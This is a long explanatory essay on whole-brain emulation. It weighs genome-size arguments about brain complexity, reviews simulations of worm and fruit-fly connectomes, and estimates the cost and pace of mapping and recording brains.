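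Simulating the genome's construction of a brain atom by atom would be hopeless. Such a simulation typically advances about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds per step, so nine months of development would take more than 10²² steps. A newborn's brain has around 10²⁵ atoms, which brings the total to about 10⁴⁷ atom updates. A computer performing 10¹⁹ updates a second, the rate Kurzweil estimated for a detailed simulation of every neuron and connection, would need about 3 × 10²⁰ years. Only living cells, therefore, can run his million lines of code at a useful speed. To get a program for an ordinary computer, scientists would have to find a much quicker way to reach the same result, and they cannot infer from the genome's size whether one exists or where to look.

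Scientists have more to work with than someone who has only the millionth row, because they can watch brains develop and interfere with them. A group at the University of Texas built a simulated cerebellum of more than ten thousand neurons. A computer made its 300,000 connections by following rules instead of a list of connections. After some tuning, the simulation learned to associate a tone with a puff of air to the eye much as animals do. This supports Kurzweil's view that a compact set of wiring rules can describe a brain region. The researchers had found the rules through long study of cells and animals, as Myers would expect. How soon others can do the same for the cortex depends on the experiments available and on the complexity brake, if there is one.

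### Too many synapses to list

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculated in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that the genome is far too small to hold a complete list of the brain's connections. Naming one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a list of 10¹⁴ connections would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, even without their strengths. That is about 460 trillion bytes, some 600,000 times the raw capacity of the genome and 18 million times Kurzweil's allowance for the brain. Most connections are local, which shortens the list. But even if every neuron chose its partners from only 10,000 neighbours, at 13 bits per connection, the list would still be about 200,000 times too long for the genome.

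The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, by contrast, has a genome large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. A table of which of its 302 neurons connect takes about 90,000 bits, and the genome can hold around 200 million. Zador notes that the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

The human genome is so small that it has to specify the brain's wiring through rules. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Zador uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for the need to compress the results of evolution into the genome. The rest of an adult brain's detail has to come from repetition, chance and experience, which is roughly what Kurzweil says.

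Zador gives experience a smaller role than Kurzweil does. He argues that most animal behaviour is innate, citing spiders that hunt from birth and colts that walk within hours. Each species of deer mouse digs a differently shaped burrow, and pups fostered by another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. The genome must therefore encode rules specific enough to produce particular skills, as well as a general ability to learn.

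The rules also took an enormous amount of trial and error to find. Zador describes evolution as a search lasting hundreds of millions of years and involving countless quadrillions of animals, each of which tested a genome by living or dying. He mentions another very short instruction, to find the network that plays Go as well as possible. As with the short training programs behind today's AI systems, nearly all the work is in carrying it out.

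Genome size is a poor guide to a brain's complexity. The marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human, so Kurzweil's method would give a far higher upper bound for the complexity of its brain's design than for ours. This doesn't make the bound invalid, but it shows how loose it can be.

To suggest how so small a genome might guide development, *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) compares it to the compressed middle layer of a variational autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes data into a few variables and generates new examples from them. In this comparison, evolution is the encoder and development is the decoder. This would explain why most traits depend on many genes. If the comparison is right, Kurzweil is right about compression, but the genome's million lines of code could not be divided into sections that each describe one circuit.

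### Networks grown from smaller networks

Zador's group tested the idea on artificial neural networks, whose connections have adjustable strengths called weights. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) gave each artificial neuron a binary label to represent the molecules on a real neuron's surface. A small "genomic" network calculated the weight of each connection in a much larger network from the labels of the two connected neurons. The researchers then measured how well the large network performed before any training of its own.

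| Task | Compression | Score before training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94 percent | 98 percent after normal training |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79 percent | 98 percent after normal training |
| Classifying small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76 percent | 89 percent after normal training |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | about 3,500-fold | nearly that of a trained network | – |

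The 322-fold result came from replacing 636,010 numbers with 1,973. Shuffling the generated weights reduced the score to 10 percent, which is chance level, so the genomic network had captured a specific arrangement of connections and not just a suitable mix of strong and weak ones.

These results show that a short description can generate a network with working skills, but not that such descriptions are easy to find. For the digits, the researchers trained the large network for a while, fitted the genomic network to its weights, regenerated the large network and repeated the cycle 500 times. They needed the training data throughout, and they say the procedure isn't a realistic model of development. Even their best compression ratio is less than a hundredth of the 600,000-fold gap that Zador calculated for the brain.

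The experiments gave only mixed support to Zador's hope that a bottleneck would make networks learn faster. The photograph classifier started ahead but improved at the same rate as an ordinary network. Weights compressed from the digit task slightly slowed learning on a similar task with pictures of clothing. Compression helped in other tests. With compression of only about fivefold, a simulated running animal learned conventional strides instead of sliding along on its back, and it adapted more quickly when the researchers increased gravity by half.

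*NeuroAI for AI Safety (2024)* describes a later variant that stores a probability distribution for each connection instead of a fixed value. This is closer to Kurzweil's picture of a genome that sets limits and leaves the details to chance.

In June 2026 Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, based mainly in Tübingen, applied the method to repeated modules, the feature of the brain on which Kurzweil and Novella disagreed. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* describes networks built from copies of one module of 20 to 80 neurons. One task was to report whether the last n digits of a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, for every n from 2 up to as many as 40. Each new module handled one more digit. The researchers compared two ways of setting the connections between modules.

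Training these connections directly added 6,400 weights to learn for every extra module of 80 neurons. When a small network generated the connections, the number of trained values hardly rose as modules were added. The generated networks also withstood random disturbance better when modules had fewer than 60 neurons, although the reduction in trained values was smaller at those sizes.

In the directly trained networks, the wiring between one pair of modules did not resemble the wiring between the next, while in the generated networks it was nearly the same each time. Both kinds of network solved the tasks, so a working network does not always need differences between copies of a module. This weakens Novella's inference from variety to complexity, though the tasks were tiny and the researchers had built the repetition within modules into the design.

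### Findings that would move either side

Kurzweil's case would gain most from a compact set of wiring rules that correctly predicted the connections in brain tissue scientists had not used to derive them. For example, a model of a few million bytes might use the gene activity of neurons in one mouse's cortex to predict their connections about as accurately as another mouse's wiring does. If a network built from those predictions also responded to sights and sounds as the tissue does, scientists would have found a short description of that tissue. Repeated failure despite good data would favour Myers's view, but it would not prove that the rules are long.

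Evidence that animals inherit large amounts of wiring information outside their DNA would invalidate the genome-based bound on the brain's complexity. Researchers could more easily test whether differences between individual neurons matter. They could take a detailed model of a piece of cortex, replace the measured differences with random ones of the same general kind, and train both versions on the same input. If the altered version learned to perform as well, Kurzweil would be right to leave the differences out of the design. If it never caught up, an engineer would have to copy details that the genome doesn't contain.

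## What a wiring diagram does and does not explain

Even if scientists found wiring rules that correctly predicted a connectome, they would still have to work out what the connected neurons do. Linden doubted that data turn into insight so easily. Biologists have been able to test this on the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, when John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the connectome of its 302 neurons. Nobody has yet produced a full simulation of the worm that biologists accept.

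### Forty years with the worm's connectome

The 1986 connectome lists about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that pass current directly from one cell to another. The map combines parts of five different worms, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Biologists have since mapped individual worms.

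A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk traces the attempts to simulate the worm. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University built a virtual worm that reacted to a poke on the head. The group did not know the electrical properties of the connections between neurons, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right reaction. David Dalrymple, a researcher at MIT, planned to measure these properties by stimulating living neurons with light many thousands of times. He wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020, but he abandoned the project in 2012. OpenWorm, an open-source project launched in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling. In the version its developers described in 2018, the simulated neurons moved the body but received no feedback from it. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm connects senses, neurons and body in a loop, and it reproduces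 the worm's zigzag movement.

All these groups lacked information that a connectome doesn't contain. A connectome shows how many synapses join two neurons, but not how strongly the first affects the second, or even whether the first excites or inhibits the second. In 2007 Sreekanth Chalasani and colleagues showed that one odour-sensing neuron in the worm releases the same transmitter, glutamate, onto two neighbours, exciting one and inhibiting the other. The neighbours have different receptors, which an ordinary electron-microscope image doesn't show.

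Neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which can drift to cells that the releasing neuron has no synapse with. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, biologists have matched 461 neuropeptide-receptor pairs in the worm. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently than the anatomy suggested, and many fast effects depended on the vesicles that release neuropeptides.

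Finally, a connectome records a nervous system's wiring at a single moment. Worms learn to approach odours they have encountered with food, but a simulation with fixed synapses can't learn.

Biologists could in principle measure all of this, so the worm's history shows that a connectome is incomplete data, not that complete data would be insufficient. To find out what scientists could learn from complete data, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording needed a system that they could record in full and already understood.

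### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the Apple I computer's processor, which is nearly identical to the one in Atari's early games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, traced all 3,510 transistors and written a simulator that calculates the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as if it were an animal and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They then applied standard neuroscience methods to the chip as it started each game.

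| Method | What they found | What engineers know about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" with different roles | There is only one physical type of transistor |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game and the rest stopped only some | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the screen | A few transistors appeared strongly "tuned" to brightness | The five they examined do not directly control brightness |
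| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another | Several real influences, with at least one missing | The missing one, from the accumulator to the registers, is basic to the chip's operation |
| Reducing the activity of all transistors to six components | Components that matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals exist, but they reveal little about how the chip processes instructions |

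An engineering student would explain the chip as a machine that repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. It adds numbers with an adder, which is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording judged the methods a failure because none of the results led towards this explanation, even though the data were perfect and many of the findings were true.

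The study also distinguishes emulating a system from understanding it. The chip's connectome was enough to simulate it perfectly, even though the methods of analysis couldn't explain it. But the programmers also knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, and neuroscientists have no equally reliable rule for neurons.

One objection to the comparison is that a brain works in parallel, tolerates damage and evolved, while a small team designed the 6502 to do one thing at a time. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but reply that most of them should make the chip easier to analyse. It has far fewer parts, they all behave predictably, and an experimenter can reach every one.

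This is a good reply, but it overlooks one way in which the chip is harder. A general-purpose processor can run any program, and Donkey Kong was in the game cartridge, so studying the transistors alone could not have explained the game. Many circuits in small animals have only one function. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) gives the example of a ring of neurons that acts as the fruit fly's compass. Its connections shift the activity around the ring as the fly turns. He adds that wiring determines function more directly in flies than in the mammalian cortex, where much depends on learning. The microprocessor therefore gives more reason for caution about the cortex than about the fly's compass. Jonas and Kording also acknowledge that experimenters might have found the adder by repeatedly feeding the chip one chosen instruction, but they doubt that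 anyone can isolate a single computation in a brain so cleanly.

### One rhythm from many settings

A small circuit in crustaceans shows what happens when researchers know the wiring but not the properties of its cells and synapses. Three groups of neurons in the stomach of a lobster or crab fire repeatedly in a fixed order to move muscles that filter food. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated this circuit with one model cell for each group and seven synapses between them. They created about 20 million versions by varying the electrical properties of the cells and the strengths of the synapses.

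About 450,000 versions, or 2 percent, produced a rhythm within the range that the researchers had measured in real lobsters. Some of these had almost indistinguishable rhythms even though a synapse was weak in one version and strong in another, because other differences in the circuit compensated.

The other 98 percent had essentially the same wiring diagram but failed to produce a normal rhythm, so nobody can derive the rhythm from the diagram alone. Nobody can work backwards from a correct rhythm to a particular animal's settings either, because hundreds of thousands of combinations produce it. A whole-brain emulation with the wrong settings may therefore behave correctly until conditions change. Marder's group later warmed these circuits from crabs and found that the rhythms were alike at ordinary temperatures but broke down differently in different animals at high temperatures.

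The result is encouraging for someone who only wants a machine that works on the same principles. An engineer who needs the stomach rhythm can use any of the 450,000 solutions and doesn't have to find the one that a given lobster uses.

### How much one neuron computes

The rule by which a single neuron turns inputs into spikes may be complicated. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to predict, to the millisecond, the spikes of a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex. They needed a network with five to eight layers. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which let in current only when glutamate arrives while the cell is already partly active. This means that neighbouring inputs strengthen one another. When they removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

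This does not establish how many artificial neurons are equivalent to a real one. The networks imitated a simulated neuron, not a living cell, and the researchers showed that one design works without ruling out a smaller one. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated neuron using fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with millions in the earlier network.

If a computer uses each adjustable number once per millisecond, simulating 10¹¹ neurons takes 10²⁰ calculations per second with a million adjustable numbers per neuron, and 10¹⁸ with ten thousand. Kurzweil's estimate for a detailed simulation, 10¹⁹, lies between these figures, so complicated neurons hardly change the dates he predicts for adequate hardware. They are a bigger problem for anyone who has to discover the rule for each type of neuron, because nobody can generate unlimited training data from living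 cells, as Beniaguev's team could from a simulation.

### Predictions that came true

Researchers have nevertheless predicted a surprising amount from the fruit fly's connectome. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 125,000 neurons using a simple rule. Each neuron adds up its inputs, which leak away over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. All the neurons have the same settings. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant, the only value the researchers adjusted. Whether it excites or inhibits depends on the transmitter the sending neuron probably uses.

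The researchers tested the model on the movement that extends the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. They simulated activating 106 types of neuron, then used light to activate the same types in living flies.

| | Proboscis extended in the fly | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right in 101 of 106 cases, or 95 percent. Always answering "no extension" would have been right in 92, or 87 percent, so the more impressive result is that 10 of the model's 11 predictions of extension were correct. The proboscis neuron fired in response to sugar in every simulation that used the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 that randomly reassigned them.

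The model's mistakes are also informative. Shiu and colleagues cite a neuron type called Phantom, which probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. In the model, every neuron is silent until something stimulates it, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. Another type, Usnea, seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model omits. The model also leaves out learning and differences in shape between neurons.

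In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) added the circuit's purpose as a second source of information. They built a network with the wiring of 64 cell types from the fly's visual system and left 734 properties of the neurons and synapses unspecified. They trained the network to detect motion in videos, without using any recordings of a fly's neural activity.

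The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Together, these ten versions correctly predicted whether a cell responds more to light or to darkness for all 32 cell types where experimenters knew the answer. The versions also identified the cells that respond to motion in a particular direction. This is weaker confirmation than Shiu's because the experiments came first, though the researchers did not fit the model to the experimental results.

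With the right wiring but random settings instead of trained ones, the network still predicted preferences for light or darkness well, but it did poorly on direction. The 50 trained versions had the same wiring but ended up with different settings, as in the lobster circuit. The method only works when researchers already know what a circuit is for, as Watts did with the auditory system.

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Sebastian Seung (2024) tried to do without that knowledge. From the connections alone, he predicted that six types of cell in the fly's visual system help it to recognise shapes. If experiments confirm this, he will have inferred function from structure, which critics of connectomics consider difficult.

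Neuroscientists who study mice have taken the opposite route and started from recordings of brain activity. In 2025 Eric Wang, Paul Fahey and colleagues published an artificial network trained on more than 900 minutes of activity from the visual cortex of eight mice watching films. It predicted responses to new films more accurately than earlier models, and after a little extra training it worked for new mice. It also predicted responses to patterns unlike the films, such as moving dots. The researchers could predict a neuron's anatomical type from what the network had learned about its responses.

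The network doesn't copy the wiring of the cortex, and its makers would have to analyse it much as they analyse a brain to learn how it produces its outputs. But they can run millions of experiments on it that would be impossible in a mouse. A companion study combined the model with a connectome of the same tissue and found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect to each other. Finding this simple rule required both kinds of data.

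### The simulated flies of 2026

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, rubs its front legs together and drinks from a bowl. In a post quoted by Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, the company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors".

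Eon, where Shiu now works, connected his brain model to an existing model of a fly's body. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), only a few kinds of neuron carried commands from the brain to the body. Two controlled turning, one controlled forward speed and one extended the proboscis. The connectome Eon used covers the brain but not the nerve cord, where a fly's leg circuits are, so the coordination of the six legs can't have come from the connectome. When The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared, Eon had not released the software that connects brain and body, and outsiders couldn't check how much of the behaviour came from that software.

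Futurism also reported that the model predicts motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy. That figure matches the result of Shiu's test of 106 cell types, which involved a single movement of the proboscis.

In *The digital sphinx* (2026), John Tuthill and three colleagues at the University of Washington connected the worm's connectome to the body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked realistically. Worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the training, not the wiring. Tuthill concludes that realistic behaviour is no evidence that a model works like the animal.

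His argument applies to any simulated fly with a trained connection between brain and body. Mineault found the same weakness in most of the online demonstrations that followed the release of a new fly connectome, including one in which a simulated fly plays the video game Beat Saber. The simulation's creator had trained it on one piece of music, and it could not play others. "We have not uploaded flies", Mineault wrote. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* that a network with the fly's wiring learned to walk with less practice than networks with other designs. That suggests the wiring is a useful starting point for training, but doesn't show that the trained network controls the body as a fly's brain does.

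In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training nothing. They used a connectome that includes the nerve cord and connected it to a body through fixed rules. Their fly reached 95 percent of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses. When they shuffled the connections, it reached 18 percent.

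One of the fixed rules, however, did much of the navigating. It compared the odour on the fly's left and right to calculate a turn, then multiplied that turn by a single number from the network, which indicated how attractive the odour was. In *The cyborg fly* (2026), Mauricio Muñoz Arias rebuilt the system and tested what happened when that number was held constant. The table gives the average number of sources reached, out of 32.

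| Source of the number | Intact wiring | Shuffled wiring | Odour-learning centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Fixed at 1 by the experimenter | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

With the turning rule switched off, the intact fly did no better than one that wandered at random. The fly therefore needed the real wiring to judge the odour, but the rule steered it. Minnick and colleagues had found a similar result when they fixed the number themselves, and they say their experiments do not show that the connectome calculates the turn.

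They also tested fifteen pathways with known roles outside the body, and seven passed every criterion. Some failures had clear causes. A fly's escape neuron triggers its jumping muscle partly through gap junctions, which are missing from the connectome, and the simulated pathway worked once the researchers added a connection to replace them. Odours produced a larger error, activating 68 percent of the neurons in a region where 5 to 10 percent respond in a real fly, until the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15 percent of its original strength.

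Muñoz Arias ran the connectomes of a female and a male fly in simulated bodies, and the results show fairly well what wiring can explain at present. Both flies extended the proboscis in response to sugar and resisted when he pushed a leg joint. Neither could coordinate six legs or stay upright in flight without a controller he had added. The male's network signalled a take-off when a dark disc approached, but the female's never did, perhaps partly because her visual system is incompletely mapped.

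His shuffling experiments also bear on Kurzweil's claim that a design can ignore the differences between individual neurons. When he exchanged connections among neurons of the same type, feeding still worked, so the exact partners did not matter there. But the same change altered the leg reflex in most of his tests. Kurzweil's simplification is therefore safe for feeding but not for the leg reflex, even in the same animal, and researchers can only find out where it is safe by testing.

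### What would count as success

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. They say an emulation needs at least an accurate connectome, diverse cell types, neurons with several electrical compartments, synapses that change with experience, and interacting chemical signals. None of the fly models has all of these. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have them all and still be wrong, and note that the field has no standard test of performance.

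The Asterisk essay proposes testing a simulated worm by its behaviour. It should respond to a poke or a flash of light as a real worm does, and keep behaving like a worm without its errors building up. Tuthill's fly shows why behaviour is not enough, so a convincing test would also have to cover the activity inside the brain.

The worm is the natural animal for such a test. The modellers would fix every setting in advance. Other researchers would then silence or stimulate neurons in combinations new to the modellers, and compare the model's predictions with the neural activity and movements of living worms. Since no two worms behave identically, the model should pass if it predicts a worm's responses about as well as another worm's responses do. It should also learn to approach an odour paired with food. The result should disappear if someone keeps the model's connection to the body but shuffles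 the wiring, or replaces the network's signals with fixed numbers, as Muñoz Arias did.

A model might pass all these tests without anyone being able to explain it, so understanding needs a different test. Jonas and Kording suggest that scientists understand part of a brain when they can describe its inputs, outputs and operation so accurately that an artificial part could replace it. But a network trained on recordings might also work as a replacement, so people would have to be able to state the description and use it to predict something new.

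The fly's compass nearly meets this standard. In the 1990s theorists studying rats proposed that a ring of neurons could track direction if nearby neurons excited one another and distant ones inhibited one another. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found a patch of activity in the fly's brain that moved around a ring as the fly turned. Two years later Jayaraman's group used light to stimulate a different part of the ring, and the patch moved there, as the theory predicted. Researchers later mapped the circuit in detail, and they could interpret the maps because they already knew what pattern of connections to look for.

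## How fast brain mapping, recording and emulation are advancing

Kurzweil's 2005 timetable assumed that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were both doubling every year. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute surveyed the field in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* in 2008, and Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed it again in 2025.

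### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom described emulation in three stages: technicians scan a preserved brain, software translates the scan into a model, and a computer runs the model. Nobody knew how much biological detail the model would need, so they listed eleven levels, from a handful of large functional modules down to quantum physics. For most levels they estimated the computing speed needed to run a human brain in real time, and the earliest year in which a million-dollar computer would reach that speed. The table covers five of the levels.

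| Level | What the model tracks | Calculations per second | Year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | When each neuron fires, and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also the voltages, currents and ion channels in many compartments of each neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also the concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
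| 7. Proteome | Also proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2048 |
| 10. Single molecules | The random behaviour of individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

Most experts at the roadmap's workshop thought level 4, 5 or 6 would be enough. Kurzweil's figure for a detailed simulation, 10¹⁹, falls between levels 4 and 5.

Researchers have not settled which level of detail to emulate. The minimal emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues describe corresponds roughly to levels 5 and 6. For simpler models, with one to five compartments per neuron, they estimate 300,000 to 4 million calculations per second per neuron, or at most about 3 × 10¹⁷ for a human brain. This is a little below the roadmap's figure for level 4. The roadmap's date for level 4 was too early. Frontier, the first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁸ calculations per second in the standard ranking, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million.

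The two surveys differ most on what is holding the field back. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main obstacles to be raw computing power and money for large scanning facilities. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short companion to the later survey, identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier. Even on hardware, Zanichelli and colleagues worry more about memory and the links between processors than about speed.

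### From a preserved brain to a wiring diagram

To make a connectome, researchers preserve a brain with chemicals, stain it with heavy metals and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. They photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software aligns the photographs and traces each neuron from one slice to the next. People then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading.

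The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are only about 50 nanometres wide, so the images need voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across. At 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre of tissue contains 10¹⁵ voxels. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and average up to 200 million voxels per second, including downtime, so one machine needs about two months per cubic millimetre. Twenty machines could image a mouse brain in four years. A human brain would take 19,000 machines ten years, and Zanichelli and colleagues quote a published estimate of 30,000 machines.

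The human brain images would fill about 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 × 10²¹ bytes), roughly 15 percent of the world's estimated digital storage capacity in 2025. Compression makes storage less of an obstacle, because one method shrinks such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing of neurons.

Proofreading is much harder to speed up. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 slices if each is 20 nanometres thick. If the software makes one tracing error per 100,000 slices on average, about 39 percent of such axons will contain an error, and a single error can attach half a neuron to the wrong cell. Zanichelli and colleagues report that correcting the local branches of one large neuron in the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours.

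*Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, the survey's project lead, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading $7–21 billion, at least 95 percent of the total. The job would take up to 17 years.

### The maps so far

| Tissue | Published | Neurons | Share of the brain | Proofread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
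| Worm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 | All | All, traced by hand |
| Fruit fly, whole brain | 2024 | About 140,000 | All | All |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | 2025 | About 120,000 | 0.2 percent | About 1,700 neurons |
| Human, 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | 2024 | About 16,000 | Less than a millionth | 104 at first release |

Mapping the nervous system of the worm C. elegans took fifteen years. White and Brenner's group tried to use a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, but it was too weak, so they traced the neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. Automatic tracing later made it possible to map the whole fly brain. When Zhihao Zheng and colleagues published images of a whole fly brain in 2018, people needed an average of 11.2 hours to reconstruct each of the first 120 neurons. The map completed in 2024 took 33 person-years of proofreading, or about half an hour per neuron.

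The mouse and human pieces contain far more wiring than the fly's brain. Software found 523 million synapses in the mouse sample, compared with about 50 million in the fly. But many of the axons in a cubic millimetre of cortex come from cells outside it, so even perfect proofreading wouldn't show where many of the signals come from. The data from the human sample, which was removed during epilepsy surgery, take up 1,400 terabytes.

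The largest complete connectome grew 460-fold in 38 years, from the worm's to the fly's, doubling every 4.3 years on average. At that rate, scientists would complete a mouse connectome around 2062 and a human one early in the next century. But two data points are a poor basis for a trend, and nearly all of the growth came in the last few years.

The next brain to be completely mapped may be that of a young zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons. A team from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one fish and then scanned the same brain. According to Schons, the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026. An American programme that began in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to be equipped to scan a whole one by 2033. Such plans also depend on funding. One of the programme's largest projects, a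 $33 million effort to map ten cubic millimetres of the hippocampus, apparently lost federal support in 2025, although the work seems to be continuing.

### What a neuron costs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent zebrafish work costs about $100. The cost has fallen 165-fold in 39 years, halving every 5.3 years. At that rate, reaching $1 per neuron would take about 35 more years, until around 2060. Mapping a human brain would then cost $86 billion, close to the survey's round figure of $100 billion.

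The worm figure seems reasonable, since it implies that a small group spent $5 million over fifteen years. The zebrafish figure fits a project that has cost more than $10 million for about 100,000 neurons, but that project had not finished proofreading. Zebrafish neurons are also much smaller than those of mammals. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. Wellcome's estimate works out at $100 to $300 per neuron, perhaps because three-quarters of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most are tiny. At the historical rate of decline, the cost per neuron would fall from $1,000 to $1 around 2078.

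The State of Brain Emulation Report nevertheless projects a cost of about $1 by 2030. To fall from $100 to $1 in five years, the cost would have to halve every nine months, seven times as fast as before. The old methods can't improve that quickly, so the projection depends on researchers replacing them.

The most important replacement is automated proofreading. In 2025 Google researchers introduced PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of corrected neurons to recognise and reject implausible joins. They reported that it raised proofreading speed 84-fold, to 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. If that means an hour of a person's time, and outsourced work costs $10 an hour, as Zanichelli and colleagues assume, proofreading a mouse brain would cost about $70 million instead of billions. A human brain would still cost about $180 billion, or $2 per neuron. Other groups still have to confirm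 that the program works as well on images from other microscopes and brain regions.

Imaging would then become the larger expense. Wellcome's figure of $200–300 million for a mouse brain works out to $3 to $4 per neuron. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so imaging one would cost $500–700 billion at the same price per cubic millimetre. Mapping either brain with today's electron microscopes would therefore cost more than $1 per neuron, even if proofreading were free.

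The proposed alternative is expansion microscopy. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging it about sixteenfold in each direction, so that the synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. They can also stain particular proteins to identify the kind of synapse, which electron microscopes mostly can't show. In 2025 Mojtaba Tavakoli and colleagues used this method to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that speed one microscope would take about 370 years to image a mouse brain, but the instrument was a standard model, so a laboratory could buy many or build faster ones.

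The nonprofit E11 Bio is trying to make tracing easier by giving each neuron a barcode, a combination drawn from 18 proteins. Software can then recognise two fragments as parts of one cell even across a gap. In a test on a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. Eighteen proteins that are each present or absent give 262,144 combinations, so about 270 neurons in a mouse brain would share each barcode, and the software would have to tell them apart by position. Getting the barcode genes into the cells is a bigger difficulty. Viruses carry the genes, and a promising virus that researchers can inject into the blood reaches only 5 to 20 percent of the cells.

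A cost of $1 per neuron by 2030 is conceivable for small brains, because automation would remove most of the expense. Schons expects the first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars once proofreading is automatic, which is still several dollars per neuron. For a human brain, the projection depends on methods that nobody has tried on more than a tiny piece of tissue.

### Recording living neurons

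A connectome lacks the properties that determine how neurons respond, so an emulation also needs recordings from living brains. Electrodes can record the timing of individual spikes, but only from few cells at once. Microscopes can record many more neurons at once if the neurons make a protein that glows when they are active, but the glow changes too slowly to show every spike.

| Animal | Neurons recorded at once | Share of all neurons | Measurements per second |
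|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 150 | Half | 1.7 |
| Young zebrafish | About 70,000 | 70–80 percent | 1 |
| Mouse | About 1 million | 1.4 percent | 2 |
| Human | About 100 | About a billionth | Thousands |

Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The worm is surprisingly difficult to record because it bends and twists as it crawls, so software loses track of which neuron is which.

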